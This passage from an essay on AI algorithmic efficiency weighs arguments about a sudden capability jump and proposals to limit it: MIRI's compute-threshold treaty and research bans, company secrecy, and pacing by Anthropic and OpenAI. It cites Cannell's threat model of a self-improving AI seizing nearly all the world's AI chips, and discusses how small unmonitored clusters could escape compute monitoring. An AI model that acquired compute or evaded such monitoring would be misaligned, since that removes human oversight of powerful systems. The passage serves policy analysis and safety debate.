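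Another reader argued that because evolution works through small changes, the brain's algorithm probably combines several innovations that were each useful alone. Engineers should therefore be able to build partly successful versions first. Someone else replied that a person who copies a modern steam engine part by part may have nothing that works until the last part is in place. Byrnes answered that a partial version might work but still do nothing that language models can't.

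METR's recent findings at Anthropic suggest that language models already speed up research considerably, which weakens Byrnes's assumption that they would remain ordinary research aids, comparable to programming tools. Language models may therefore contribute a lot to any new algorithm, and the world would already have very capable AI when it arrived. The jump would then be smaller, but it could also happen sooner.

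In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell argues that a sudden software gain of many orders of magnitude is unlikely because the brain is already efficient. An AI system trying to improve itself very quickly would have to find more chips instead. He estimated in 2023 that the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips, which could together perform about 1e26 FLOP a day.

Cannell assumes that each step beyond human level takes ten times more compute than the last. If human-level AI took 1e26 FLOP to train, the next step would take about ten days on the entire 2023 stock of chips. If it took 1e24, the AI could perhaps climb three steps in a week, but only if it controlled nearly all of those chips and could use them together efficiently. The stock has grown greatly since then, so these times would now be shorter. Cannell considers a very fast jump possible but unlikely.

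One reader of *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* worried about a slower process, in which software improves about a hundredfold in 6 to 12 months. Another objected that the same argument could suggest that humans would never pull far ahead of other animals. Cannell's conclusion also depends on his uncertain claim that evolution found nearly the best algorithm. Even if he is right, his estimate allows a hundredfold saving on a 1e26 run, enough to widen access and make compute thresholds ineffective.

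### Restricting research on algorithms

The most detailed proposal to stop efficiency gains comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 1e24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 1e22 and 1e24. No one could keep the equivalent of more than 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility.

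At the speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would take 18 days to perform 1e22 FLOP and about five years to perform 1e24. But training runs below these thresholds could produce much more capable models if algorithms improved. The table shows the effective compute of a run just below each threshold, relative to today's methods.

| Threshold | Today | After a 10x gain | After a 100x gain |
|---|---|---|---|
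| MIRI's threshold for approval | 1e22 FLOP | 1e23 FLOP | 1e24 FLOP |
| MIRI's ban | 1e24 FLOP | 1e25 FLOP | 1e26 FLOP |
| Anthropic's proposal | 1e25 FLOP | 1e26 FLOP | 1e27 FLOP |
| SB 53 | 1e26 FLOP | 1e27 FLOP | 1e28 FLOP |

After a hundredfold gain, someone with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore train a model in 18 days that is as capable as one trained today at the agreement's limit. Scher and colleagues expect that governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which they consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They also worry about sudden improvements that come with little warning, and about new kinds of AI that need far less compute.

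Their draft would therefore restrict research that greatly reduces the compute needed to train general-purpose AI. It would also restrict methods for training across many small sites and work on more efficient AI chips. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Researchers could still develop AI for specific uses such as medical diagnosis, provided the work didn't advance general abilities. That boundary would be hard to enforce, because a better way to train a medical model might also work for a general one.

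To enforce the rules, officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, place auditors in some organisations and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They think intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret project, but a few people working on a new kind of AI with ordinary hardware would be much harder to find.

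The United States has restricted research before. A 1946 law made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it. The courts never settled whether this violated free speech, because the government dropped a 1979 case against a publication that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb. Biologists have also limited their research voluntarily, agreeing at the 1975 Asilomar conference not to perform certain dangerous genetic experiments.

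Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The agreement they propose would sacrifice useful AI, impose costs on industry, risk exposing secrets to foreign inspectors and give governments powers they could abuse. But they argue that the present course could leave as few as one to ten people in control of superintelligence, which they consider a greater threat to freedom. They also accept that governments don't yet have the political will for the agreement.

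Byrnes is more pessimistic. He thinks the most dangerous research consists of openly published experiments with toy models, and that governments are so unlikely to regulate it that the idea isn't worth discussing. If his algorithm existed, monitoring large data centres would help only slightly.

Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models also makes agreements based on compute look less secure. backslashN cites a proposal called Plan A, which would make algorithmic advances public because governments would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute than Plan A's designers thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. One reader concluded that secret projects would be easier and a pause couldn't last as long.

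Nesov replied that this depends on which models are dangerous. He guessed that a model as good as the first Fable would still take about 1e26 FLOP with the best methods of 2026. That is 100 times MIRI's limit, so a hundredfold efficiency gain would reduce the compute needed to that limit.

### Keeping efficient methods secret

Companies can slow the spread of efficient methods without a treaty by not publishing them. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish said he redacted METR's report partly because helping others go faster would increase the risks METR was worried about. He also cited commercial sensitivity, so outsiders can't tell how much of the secrecy was for safety.

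But the redactions prevent other people from checking the evidence. METR said this forced the public to rely on METR's judgement more than it considered ideal. It also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report, published in August, had understated the acceleration.

Secrecy also keeps the benefits of cheaper training from universities and small companies, and it gives the leaders a larger advantage. It doesn't stop other researchers from making the same discovery, and simple ideas may be especially hard to keep secret. Byrnes thinks that slowing the sudden jump he predicts would require excellent secrecy and one group with a large lead that it was willing to use for safety tests. He expects this to delay the jump by months at best.

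### Pacing development

Another approach is to let research continue but slow the use of its results. In September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. He also proposed placing outside evaluators in the companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the proposal. Anthropic has since delayed pretraining its next large model until January 2027.

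OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that nobody would cross until they could monitor AI well enough. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he thinks AI systems could produce many fundamental advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, because researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years. He expects AI to help with safety research too, but probably not fast enough to keep up.

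Pacing delays useful AI as well as dangerous AI, and a company that slows down alone may lose its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* adds that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to build superintelligence, and that even its best safety practices are badly inadequate.

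Pausing large training runs also doesn't stop efficiency from improving, since researchers can keep testing new methods in smaller runs. If efficiency tripled during a one-year pause, the first large run afterwards would have three times the effective compute on the same chips.
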